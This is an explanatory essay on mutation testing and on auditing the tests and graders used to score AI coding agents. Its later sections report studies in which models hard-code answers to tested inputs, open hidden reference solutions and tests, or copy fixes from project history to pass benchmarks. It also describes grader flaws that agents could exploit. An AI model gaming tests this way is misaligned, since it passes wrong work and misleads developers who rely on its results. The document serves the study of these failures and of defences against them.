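The tests at 10 and 30 kill two of the first four mutants, for a mutation score of 50%. They miss `age <= 18` and `age < 19`, which differ from the original only at 18 when ages are whole numbers. Adding the test at 18 kills both and raises the score to 100%, although coverage does not change.

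The result also depends on which mutants the tool produces. If it had changed 18 to 17 instead of to 19, the mutant would have charged 17-year-olds, and all three tests would still have passed, because only a test at age 17 would kill it.

The fifth mutant, `age <= 17`, changes both the comparison and the number. A tool that makes one change at a time would not produce it, but a language model asked for a subtle fault might. For whole-number ages, "at or below 17" means the same as "below 18", so the mutant is equivalent to the original and no test can kill it. Better tests therefore cannot raise the raw score above 4 out of 5.

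If the function also accepts fractional ages, the same mutant is a real fault, because `fee(17.5)` returns 0 in the original and 10 in the mutant. Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on which inputs are allowed, and the code may not specify them.

### Mutants that no test can kill

A person can easily see that the mutant `age <= 17` is equivalent to the original, but no program can decide equivalence for every possible mutant. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P to the end and then returns 0, and a mutant that returns 1 instead. If P finishes, the two return different values, so a test can distinguish them. If P runs forever, neither returns, so they are equivalent. A program that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

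In practice, tools catch the easy cases. Trivial Compiler Equivalence compiles the original and the mutant and compares the resulting files. If the files are identical, the programs behave identically. Java compilers do little optimisation, so an extended version, TCE+, runs an optimiser on both files before comparing them. If the files still differ, the mutant may still be equivalent, so a person has to check it.

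Checking by hand whether a mutant is equivalent takes about 15 minutes, according to an earlier estimate cited in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024). The researchers studied Code Defenders, a game in which students write mutants of Java classes and tests to kill them. The tests killed 16,595 of 18,223 mutants. A killed mutant cannot be equivalent, so at most 8.9% of the mutants could be. Checking the other 1,628 by hand would still have taken about 400 hours, so Straubinger and colleagues used TCE and TCE+ and then inspected a sample of the rest.

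People also make mistakes, and nearly two-thirds of the players could not accurately identify equivalent mutants. In the game, a player who suspects that a mutant is equivalent can challenge its creator to write a test that kills it. Such a test proves that the mutant was not equivalent, but failing to write one doesn't prove that it was.

Leaving an equivalent mutant in the set lowers the score a little, but wrongly removing a killable mutant hides a gap in the tests. Kabir and colleagues discarded a mutant if either of two reviewers considered it equivalent. This rule works for a benchmark, where another mutant can replace the discarded one, but it is riskier for a developer looking for missing tests.

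Equivalent mutants matter less to a developer who only wants to compare two test suites on the same code. They lower both suites' raw scores by enlarging the same denominator, but they do not change which suite has killed more mutants.

### Tests that fail on the original code

A kill counts only if the test passes on the original code. Suppose a model misreads the fee rule and asserts that `fee(18)` is 0. This test fails on the original, which returns 10. It passes on `age <= 18` and `age < 19`, the two mutants that a correct test at 18 would kill, and fails on the other three.

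A tool that treated every failure as a kill would therefore count three of the five mutants as killed by this wrong test, including `age <= 17`, which no valid test can kill. A test with a misspelt import would score 100% because it fails on everything, and adding it to a weak suite would raise the suite's score to 100% too. This is why Straubinger and colleagues first removed every test that failed to compile or failed on the unchanged class.

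The same rule discards correct tests when the original code is wrong. If the programmer had written `age <= 18` by mistake, the correct test at 18 would fail and the developer would discard it. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for tests of buggy code because the first step would have removed the tests that had found the bug. A mutation score therefore measures how well tests would detect later changes to the code, assuming its present behaviour is right.

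A test that passes on the original program can still kill a mutant by accident. If a mutant returns nothing where the test expects an object, the test may crash on the next line without any assertion checking the value. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, counts this as a kill. Shi and colleagues wanted to measure only the assertions, so they gave no credit for such crashes.

### Mutants from rules and mutants from models

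A language model can also write mutants. It can use the names, comments and purpose of the code, so the faults it introduces need not be changes to a single symbol. One mutant in SWE-Mutation swaps the username and email parameters of a function that creates user accounts. Another makes a function that should only check a user's data also delete part of it. Rules such as those in the table above would not produce either mutant.

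Sun and colleagues started from 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 created mutants by planting new faults in the fixed code. Each mutant had to change only files that the fix had touched, compile, and fail at least one of the tests that had exposed the original bug. To remove easy mutants, they also had a model write ten test suites for each task. They kept the 1,664 mutants that more than three suites failed to catch and that ranked in the top half for survival.

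They compared the agent with random rule-based changes and with a model that saw a few examples but could not explore the project:

| | Rules | Model with examples | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants that compile | 100% | 84% | 93% |
| Valid mutants caught by the tests that exposed the real bug | 39% | 59% | 70% |
| Real bugs with at least one such mutant | 38% | 72% | 100% |
| Mutants killed by model-written tests, average of seven models | 71% | 55% | 40% |

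The first three rows come from a sample of 100 mutants for 25 bugs. They favour the agent, which saw the tests that had exposed the bug and was told to make one of them fail, whereas the rules were applied at random. The last row is partly a selection effect, because Sun and colleagues had kept only mutants that earlier model-written tests often missed. The agent's mutants are clearly harder to kill, but the table does not show how much of this is due to greater realism.

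Harder mutants make it easier to compare models. Six of the seven models killed between 72 and 75% of the rule-based mutants, but between 33 and 64% of the agent's mutants. In a second task, where the models improved existing tests, using DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-Coder instead of Claude to write the mutants changed the scores by less than 1.5 percentage points.

In SWE-Mutation, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, killed 63.7% of the mutants with tests it wrote from scratch in the simpler of two agent set-ups, but only 29.8% of its suites both failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 36.2% and 10.2%. SWE-Mutation defines a kill without stating that the suite must first pass on the correct code, so some kills may come from broken suites. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

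Some mutants in the benchmark are not faults that a good suite should catch. One of the agent's strategies is to reword an error message, for example from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". A test that kills this mutant has to check the exact wording, so it would also reject a harmless rewrite.

Rules therefore remain attractive for routine use. They take almost no compute to apply, their mutants nearly always compile, and a developer can list exactly which kinds of fault the score covers. Model-written mutants are more useful when the tests already kill most of the rule-based ones, or when the developer is concerned about a kind of fault that no simple rule produces.

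### Full coverage with a low score

The fee example has a 50-point gap between coverage and mutation score, but the gap can be much larger. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a function for which model-written tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants.

That is an extreme case, but the averages also diverge. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 100 solutions to medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. They compared a plain request to Llama-3.3 with EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests with high coverage, and with their own method, MutGen:

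| Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 99.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.3, plain request | 96.3% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.3 with MutGen | 98.4% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

EvoSuite had the highest coverage and the lowest mutation score. Coverage was near its maximum for all three methods, so it hardly distinguished them. The mutation scores would probably have been higher on randomly selected problems, because the comparison excluded problems where both EvoSuite and MutGen had killed every mutant.

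MutGen prompts the model to write more tests by showing it the mutants that its tests have not killed. One function in the study checks whether a date is valid. For April, the original rejects days below 1, and one mutant also rejects day 1. With a plain request, the model tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, which give the same result in both versions. Its mutation score for this function was still 53% after four rounds. MutGen's first attempt scored 70%, repairing a failed test added 13 points, and two further rounds brought the score to 100%.

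These scores probably overstate how well MutGen finds bugs. The model saw descriptions of the same mutants that later determined its score, and Wang, Xu and colleagues left tests on real bugs to future work. The method also treats the code under test as correct. When an assertion expects one value and the code returns another, the model is instructed to replace the expected value with the returned one. If the fee function had the `<=` bug, this step would change a correct test, expecting 10 at age 18, into one expecting 0. The new test would pass and could kill mutants, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug.

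Some mutants survived after four rounds. In a second set of functions, MutGen killed 94% of arithmetic mutants but only 69% of those that removed a call to a procedure with no return value. Some surviving mutants affected a variable that had little influence on the result, and some mutants that the tests didn't reach were in code that never runs.

### Whether mutants stand in for real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also find real bugs. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined this using 230,000 mutants and 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five large Java programs.

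For each bug, the study compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the bug. Because the two suites differed in only that test, any difference in the mutants they killed had to come from it. In 258 of the 480 pairs of suites, the added test did not increase coverage, so a developer looking only at coverage would have seen no reason to write it.

Just and colleagues found that 73% of the real bugs were coupled to common kinds of mutants, meaning that tests that detect the mutants also tend to detect the bug. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% had no coupled mutants. Across developer-written and automatically generated suites, killing mutants correlated with finding real bugs more strongly than statement coverage did. The correlation between killing mutants and finding real bugs held when they accounted for coverage.

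However, the bugs were not a random sample. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 possible bug fixes and kept only those they could isolate and reproduce with a developer's test. The sample therefore leaves out bugs that nobody noticed or could easily test, and mutants may well represent those less accurately.

The coupling between mutants and real bugs also looks weaker under a stricter definition. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real bugs, taking into account how many tests fail and why. By this standard, about half of the bugs had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a bug. A test suite can therefore score much higher by killing mutants that aren't strongly coupled to any of the known bugs.

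Another difficulty is that mutation score and real-bug detection may rise together simply because both depend on the size of the test suite. A suite of 200 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more bugs than a suite of 20. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues in which the correlation between mutation score and real-bug detection largely disappeared among suites of the same size. An earlier study by Inozemtseva and Holmes found much the same for the correlation between coverage and mutation score.

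Both of those studies relied mainly on human-written tests. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a fix. Suite size and mutation score were barely correlated (the coefficient was close to 0), perhaps because most models wrote around ten tests per method.

When the models had seen the correct code, coverage and mutation scores helped show which models wrote better tests. For example, models with higher average branch coverage also tended to kill more mutants, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was still 0.78 when every suite had ten tests. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 13 data points, one for each model and reasoning setting.

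Within a single model, the relationships were much weaker, and the correlation between coverage and real-bug detection was typically below 0.2. This matters for filtering training data, because a filter usually chooses among outputs of the same model. But each model wrote one suite for each version of a method, so the analysis compared suites for different methods, some much harder to test than others. It does not show whether the better-scoring of two suites for the same method is more likely to find a bug.

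When the models had seen the buggy code, coverage no longer reliably showed whether their tests found the bug. The scores are therefore most useful for protecting correct code against later mistakes, which is already the assumed purpose of mutation testing.

### Behaviour that neither score checks

Even when the code is correct, tests with a high mutation score can leave important behaviour unchecked. Shi and colleagues found that tests often omitted null, empty and negative inputs, and had gaps in how they checked errors, conditions and returned objects. They counted behaviours that lacked an adequate check, so their figures show where tests could miss a bug but not how many bugs exist.

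Some code gets no mutants because the mutation tool has no rule for changing it. PIT's standard operators produced mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. When Shi and colleagues deleted these statements, the tests detected fewer than half of the deletions.

A mutation score can also mislead because an easy kill counts as much as a demanding one. Under one measure, an `if` condition counted as checked if the tests killed any of its PIT mutants, and the tests checked 93% of conditions. Shi and colleagues instead forced each condition to be always true and then always false, and gave full credit only if the tests detected both changes. The score fell to 0.448 out of 1. Much of the difference comes from the stricter scoring, but a test that detects only one of the changes still leaves half of the decision unchecked.

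Assertions can also be too broad. When Shi and colleagues replaced the contents of a returned object with default values, the tests detected the change in 53 of 163 cases. Many of the tests seem to have checked that the code returned an object without checking its contents closely. Similarly, a test that accepts any error will pass when the code raises the wrong one.

Branch coverage can also be complete when a case in a compound condition is untested. For example, if a Java function begins with `if (text == null || text.isEmpty())`, one test with an empty string and one with an ordinary string run both branches, but neither checks what happens when `text` is null.

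### Running cost

The basic running time is the number of mutants multiplied by the time the tests take. A suite that runs in 30 seconds takes more than eight hours for 1,000 mutants on one machine.

Several shortcuts reduce this without changing the score. The tool can run only the tests that reach the changed line, stop at the first one that fails, and spread the mutants over many machines. Other shortcuts leave mutants out, such as mutating only the function under test or the lines that have just changed, or using a small set of varied operators. Kabir and colleagues used at most ten mutants per program, citing earlier research in which a reduced set of operators detected nearly as many faults as a full one.

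Random sampling also works if an approximate score is enough. With a true score *s* and a random sample of *n* mutants, the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With 100 mutants, the standard error of the mutation score is at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a suite that kills 50% of the mutants from one that kills 80%, but not to rank suites that kill 80% and 83%.

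Large companies now use mutation testing at scale. *Long Term Effects of Mutation Testing*, a study from Google, reports that mutation tools did not work on complex systems until recently, but now do. The study analysed about 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests and left fewer mutants alive over time. It also examined real bugs that Google had already fixed, and suggests that mutation testing on the changes that introduced them would have reported a surviving mutant that could have led someone to prevent them. Testing one change at a time also avoids having to mutate the whole codebase at once.

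Wang, Xu and colleagues report that Meta's engineers used language models to write both mutants and tests for privacy-critical apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. Model-written mutants bring back the problem of equivalent mutants, however, because a person or a tool has to decide which survivors a test could kill.

The total machine time for training data is large but manageable. If each of Repo-Smith's 74,518 examples had 20 mutants and testing each mutant took five seconds, checking them all would take about 2,070 machine-hours, or less than a day on 100 machines.

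## Finding out whether wrong work can pass

A mutation score measures how well a set of tests detects small errors in one piece of code. A developer who wants to grade thousands of outputs with a check also needs to know how often it passes wrong outputs and how often it fails correct ones.

Suppose a model has to write the `fee` function from the description "visitors under 18 enter free and everyone else pays 10", and the earlier tests at ages 10 and 30 grade the result. The faulty version with `<=` passes both, which is a false pass caused by weak tests. A false fail can occur if another test requires the exact message "Invalid age" for an age of −5, because a function can follow the description without producing that message. A model could also pass the tests without doing the task, by writing a function that recognises the tested ages and returns the expected fees without applying any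 rule. This is called test exploitation. Adding a test at 18 would not prevent it, because a model that can see the tests could add 18 to its list.

False fails waste good work and can also lower the share of accepted traces that are sound. In the earlier example of 100 traces, tests that caught half of the wrong outputs accepted 76 traces, of which 53% were sound. If the same tests also rejected a fifth of the right outputs, they would accept about 66 traces, of which 49% would be sound.

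### Wrong fixes that pass

By 2015, researchers building automatic program-repair tools had noticed that a patch (a set of code changes) can pass every test and still be wrong. In 2023, the EvalPlus project showed that the same problem affected language models' scores. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), EvalPlus gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, about 80 times its original number of tests.

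Most later audits concern SWE-bench and its successors, which ask a model to resolve real issues in software projects. The tests come from the pull request with which the project's developers originally resolved the issue. Those developers wanted to confirm that their own fix worked and had no reason to anticipate the wrong fixes a model might submit.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in x or y. The original test had missing values in both at once. One model's patch handled that case but raised an error when only x had missing values. To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o write new tests, then ran them on the developers' fix and on each model's patch that had passed the original tests. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided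 why.

An audit of two subsets of SWE-bench found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passes. The script that reads the test logs also contributed to these errors, because it misidentified tests whose log entries ran over two lines. In SWE-bench Verified, new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a corrected script exposed 79. An audit therefore has to cover the program that collects the results as well as the tests.

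Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For each fix, GPT-5 first wrote tests to cover related lines that the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added more tests to reject any that also passed the new ones. The researchers ran the expanded tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, and 2,184 (20%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

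The extra coverage raised the number of tasks with at least one rejected patch only from 190 to 198, whereas the tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%. An audit may find few false passes because its own tests are weak.

Another approach is to ask a model for patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 22% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so the paper also counted only differences on inputs that the issue mentions, which gave rates of 8% and 22%.

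An auditor who did not compare the passing patches with the developers' fix would have counted some correct patches as false passes. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the fix, 31% of its supposedly wrong patches that passed the tests were the same as the fix. For a small bug, the shortest way to pass the tests is often to fix the bug.

Rajan also audited data that developers had already used to train models. The training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, included only runs whose patches passed the tests. Among 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the issue described. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong. A second reviewer agreed on 56 of those but flagged another 32, so the rate depends somewhat on the reviewer. No person labelled the patches.

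The rates in different audits vary enormously:

| Audit | Work that had passed | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 patches on SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS's tests | The same patches | 19.8% |
| *TestJack* (2026) | 4,487 runs on five benchmarks | 34.4% |
| Rajan, SWE-agent-LM data | 873 patches | 6.9% |
| Rajan, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces | 384 runs | 2.3% |
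| Rajan, DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 patches | 0.9% |

*TestJack* writes new tests for each run, aimed at requirements that the run's patch might violate. Rajan reports that it refuted 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, while Rajan's own audit confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 40% of the patches gave a different answer from the reference on a stated requirement, but Rajan required three model verdicts before counting a patch as wrong. The two audits used different models and runs, but much of the gap probably comes from how much evidence each required. A false-pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the audit required and how strong its tests were.

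### Right fixes that fail

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove unfair tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and 500 were kept. OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the tests rejected correct submissions in at least 59.4% of the 138.

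The 138 tasks probably included a disproportionate number with unfair tests, because a good model will often fail such tasks. The rate across the full benchmark was therefore probably lower than 59.4%, but it was at least 16%, since 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise*. An automated pipeline judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human annotators judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

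Two groups have tried to repair the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* revised 102 of 119 tasks with publicly reported problems, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. In 75 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task did not specify. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), leaving 642. The 66% is not a false-fail rate, because it covers many kinds of defect, including weak tests and instructions that contradict the tests.

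Training tasks have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each assertion in the relevant tests with the task description. If an assertion seemed to require something the description didn't state, an agent had to write a different fix that satisfied the description and show that the tests rejected it. By this standard, the tests wrongly rejected a valid fix in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed 963 of these. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but a model still judges whether that fix is reasonable.

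The usual repair in that audit was to add the missing requirement to the description and leave the tests unchanged. For the fee function, the description would gain a sentence about negative ages, so that a model that failed would at least have had the information it needed.

Making tests stricter to stop false passes can create new false fails. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting their results, but without the inspection, the tests would have rejected valid work.

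Many new tests are broken. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the developers' fix. The causes included wrong import paths and an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. A model judge did not reliably detect the failures. By running the code, Rajan could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, and 30 of them were wrong. Before Rajan began discarding tests that failed on the developers' fix, the judge rated seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

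As with mutants, every new test should pass on a known right solution and fail on the wrong one it targets. A test that does both may still be unfair, because it may require peculiarities of that right solution and so reject other right ones. A second right solution, written differently, can expose this problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues approximated this check by having a model vary the developers' fix without changing what it does, and loosening any test that rejected a variant.

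### Planting errors to test the grader

Some graders are not test suites. They may be model judges, or programs that inspect files and databases after an agent has finished. A developer can still audit them in the way that mutants audit a test suite:

1. Collect work that is known to be good.
2. Put one error into each copy and record what it is.
3. Run the grader on the copies and count the errors it misses.
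4. Run it on the unaltered work and count the false alarms.

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben et al., 2026) applied this to class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a system and how they relate. Several diagrams can suit the same written description, so there is no answer key, but a good diagram is easy to make worse. The researchers introduced 11 kinds of error into 50 diagrams, producing 547 faulty copies. Six judges (three models with two prompts each) then listed the problems they found in every copy.

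A judge got credit only if one of the problems it listed matched the planted error. A program decided this by comparing the meaning of the two descriptions. On a hand-labelled sample, 86% of the matches it accepted were right, and it found 95% of the true ones. Overall, the judges detected 82.4% of the planted errors, but the rate depended on the kind:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Removed an attribute | 62% |
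| Removed a class | 73% |
| Removed a relationship | 73% |
| Added a technical class that does not belong | 87% |
| Added a class from an unrelated field | 96% |
| Added an attribute from an unrelated field | 98% |

The judges noticed improper additions more often than omissions. An average over many obvious additions would hide their weakness at spotting omissions, just as a mutation score can hide a gap in the tests when many of the mutants are easy to kill.

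False alarms matter because a judge that lists many problems will sometimes hit the planted one by luck. GPT-5-mini detected 87% of the planted errors, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.3-Codex. But human reviewers considered only 36% of the problems it reported in unaltered diagrams valid, compared with 64% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These verdicts are uncertain, since the reviewers initially agreed on only 65% of the reported problems.

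For tasks that an agent performs on a computer, the grader is often a program that inspects the final state. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 such programs, which a language model had written for office and shopping tasks. Most checked whether the results of a run were consistent with one another, and 76 used only values computed during the run. Suppose an agent has to add up last year's expenses and email the total. A check that the email matches the spreadsheet will pass even if the agent used the wrong year, because both contain the same wrong total.

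To remedy this, they performed each task correctly once and stored all the intermediate values. The grader then calculates the expected result from the stored values and takes only the final output from the run it is grading. They also compared each run's outputs and saved data directly with the correct ones.

The researchers tested these graders by planting 17,857 wrong values in 417 tasks, many of which were built by joining shorter tasks. The graders' own checks caught 31% of the errors, and the direct comparison caught another 36%. The remaining 33% left the compared outputs and data unchanged, so many were probably harmless, like equivalent mutants. The researchers kept the 327 tasks whose checks caught at least half of the planted errors. Only three tasks would have qualified without the stored values and the direct comparison.

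A check can also pass because it has nothing to examine. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 checks with this flaw in their own released agent software, all of which had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in the formats of a reference list, so it never examined an invented citation in any other format.

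After the researchers repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 outputs with the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs. When the researchers introduced a new kind of damage, the checks accepted 23.3%. A developer who repairs a grader should therefore reserve some kinds of error for the final measurement.

Planting errors in correct outputs can reveal grader faults that an AI agent looking for shortcuts misses. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks and damaged them by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or inserting missing values. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. An AI agent told to find shortcuts had attempted four of these five tasks and scored zero on all four.

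### Agreement between solutions and tests

Planting errors requires work that is known to be right. A developer generating new problems may have only a model's solutions and a model's tests, either of which could be wrong. In *Think Like You Execute* (2025), Thakur, Saxena and colleagues at IBM Research use agreement between the solutions and tests to choose which of them to keep, a method adapted from the CodeT system (2022).

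For each problem, a model writes several solutions and, separately, a set of tests. A program runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass and fail exactly the same tests. Each group *C* gets a score:

$$\text{Score}(C) = |C| \times |T_p(C)|$$

Here |*C*| is the number of solutions in the group and |*T*ₚ(*C*)| is the number of tests they all pass. In one example, a model wrote five solutions and 25 tests. Four solutions passed the same 18 tests, so their group scored 4 × 18 = 72. The other solution passed five tests and scored 1 × 5 = 5. The pipeline keeps the shortest and most readable solution from the highest-scoring group, along with the group's tests. It later uses both to check explanations against execution records.

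The score is the number of matching solutions multiplied by the number of tests they pass, so a large value for one doesn't guarantee a high score. A single solution that passes all 25 tests scores only 25, and five matching solutions that pass two tests score 10.

Thakur and colleagues checked the score on problems with known solutions. When the best group scored above 60, its solution was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 6.1% when it scored below 15. The score works well as a filter if the developer can discard problems with low scores. Taking the best group for every problem is less reliable. With five solutions and 25 tests, this matched the known solution for 84.9% of 500 problems. Using 20 solutions and 50 tests improved the result somewhat but needed 1,000 runs per problem instead of 125.

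The method assumes that wrong solutions usually differ from one another. If each of five solutions independently has a 20% chance of containing a particular mistake, the chance that at least four contain it is 0.7%. But if the mistake comes from a phrase that the model always misreads, and 20% of problems contain such a phrase, all five solutions to those problems will share the mistake.

The tests can also share the mistake. Given a description in which "children up to 18" enter free, a model may consistently include 18-year-olds even though the museum meant to charge them. Its solutions will use `<=`, its tests will check that `fee(18)` is 0, and the wrong group will get a high score. A solution with the intended rule would fail the test at 18 and fall into a smaller group. Asking the same model for more solutions would only strengthen the wrong result.

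Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that solutions can agree and all be wrong in the same way. Their pipeline has this risk because a single model, Mistral-Small-24B, wrote both the solutions and the tests. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### How often models exploit tests

Stronger tests reduce false passes, but a model may still look for a way around them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks, and the rate of test exploitation varied widely between the two. In ImpossibleBench (2025), the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by violating it. The models exploited the tests in 78 to 100% of these tasks. On EvilGenie, where nearly all the tasks are solvable, each model exploited the tests in at most 2 of 100 attempts.

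*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found a similar contrast with earlier models. Coding agents received 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with most of the tests and the script that runs them. The agents could read and edit everything. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 wrote answers to specific tests into its code in 0.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 2.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none.

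In the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules, and the three models exploited the tests in four, three and two cases. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the pattern suggests that false fails encourage exploitation, because an honest solution may be unable to pass.

Some solutions are harder to classify. In 21% of the clear problems, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rough rule that worked for many of the test cases but did not solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately because such a rule may also be a sincere attempt to do as well as possible.

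Roth and colleagues also measured exploitation without relying on a judge. They took 89 command-line tasks and put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could access. A monitor recorded whenever the agent opened them. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. The average rate across all five models was higher on harder tasks.

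These figures need careful reading because the note in the folder, as printed in the study, explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. That run is still useless to a developer collecting reasoning traces, but it differs from concealed cheating.

### What audits find in the graders

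Flaws that could let wrong work pass are much more common than actual exploits. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to examine ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws. Many came from poor separation between the agent and the grader: they shared an environment, the grader relied on results the agent could alter, or the agent had more permissions than it needed. Other graders left the answers accessible to the agent, matched keywords instead of checking the work, or used a model judge that text in the submission could influence. The auditor got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task.

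That measures what an attacker could do, but there are also real cases. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, which reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's own history. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding models that did the same there.

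Careful repair reduces the opportunities for wrong work to pass but does not remove them. After engineers had spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Rajan sampled 100 of its tasks and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each without the tests and one with them. The model produced a wrong patch that passed in 23 tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the queries in the tests. The same attack worked on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and on 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a command-line benchmark.

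### What the defences achieve

One defence is to keep some tests hidden until the model has finished. EvilGenie hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the clear problems, the hidden tests caught every solution that had passed the visible tests with hard-coded answers. They were less useful against solutions based on rough rules. Hidden tests from the same source as the visible ones have the same gaps, and three such solutions from Claude Sonnet 4 passed both sets because neither contained the cases on which they failed.

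The hidden tests also rejected a few honest solutions that missed an edge case or ran too slowly, so failing a hidden test can show that a solution is wrong, but not whether the model was trying to cheat.

Gabor and colleagues had more success with a model judge that read the submitted code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 found every case of exploitation or rough rules that human reviewers confirmed and raised one false alarm. But the reviewers confirmed only 12 such cases, and they mostly read solutions that a detector had already flagged, so they could have missed others. A table of answers in a short program is easier to notice than a false step in a long argument, which may explain why this judge did better than those that graded reasoning.

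Another defence is to put the grader where the model cannot change it. The model submits its output, and a separate environment runs that output against its own copy of the tests. Rajan reports that one group combined this isolation with repeated rounds of attack and repair on Terminal-Bench, and Claude Opus 5's success rate as an attacker fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. These figures do not show how much of the fall came from isolation alone.

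Wang, Li and colleagues also alternated attacks and repairs. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, they reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. On two of these, their auditor found no more exploits after at most three rounds. But the same auditor had guided the repairs, so a new attacker might still find exploits, just as a new kind of error got past the repaired checks in *Bounded Loops*. Isolation also doesn't stop a submission that contains a table of answers, because the table is part of the submission itself.

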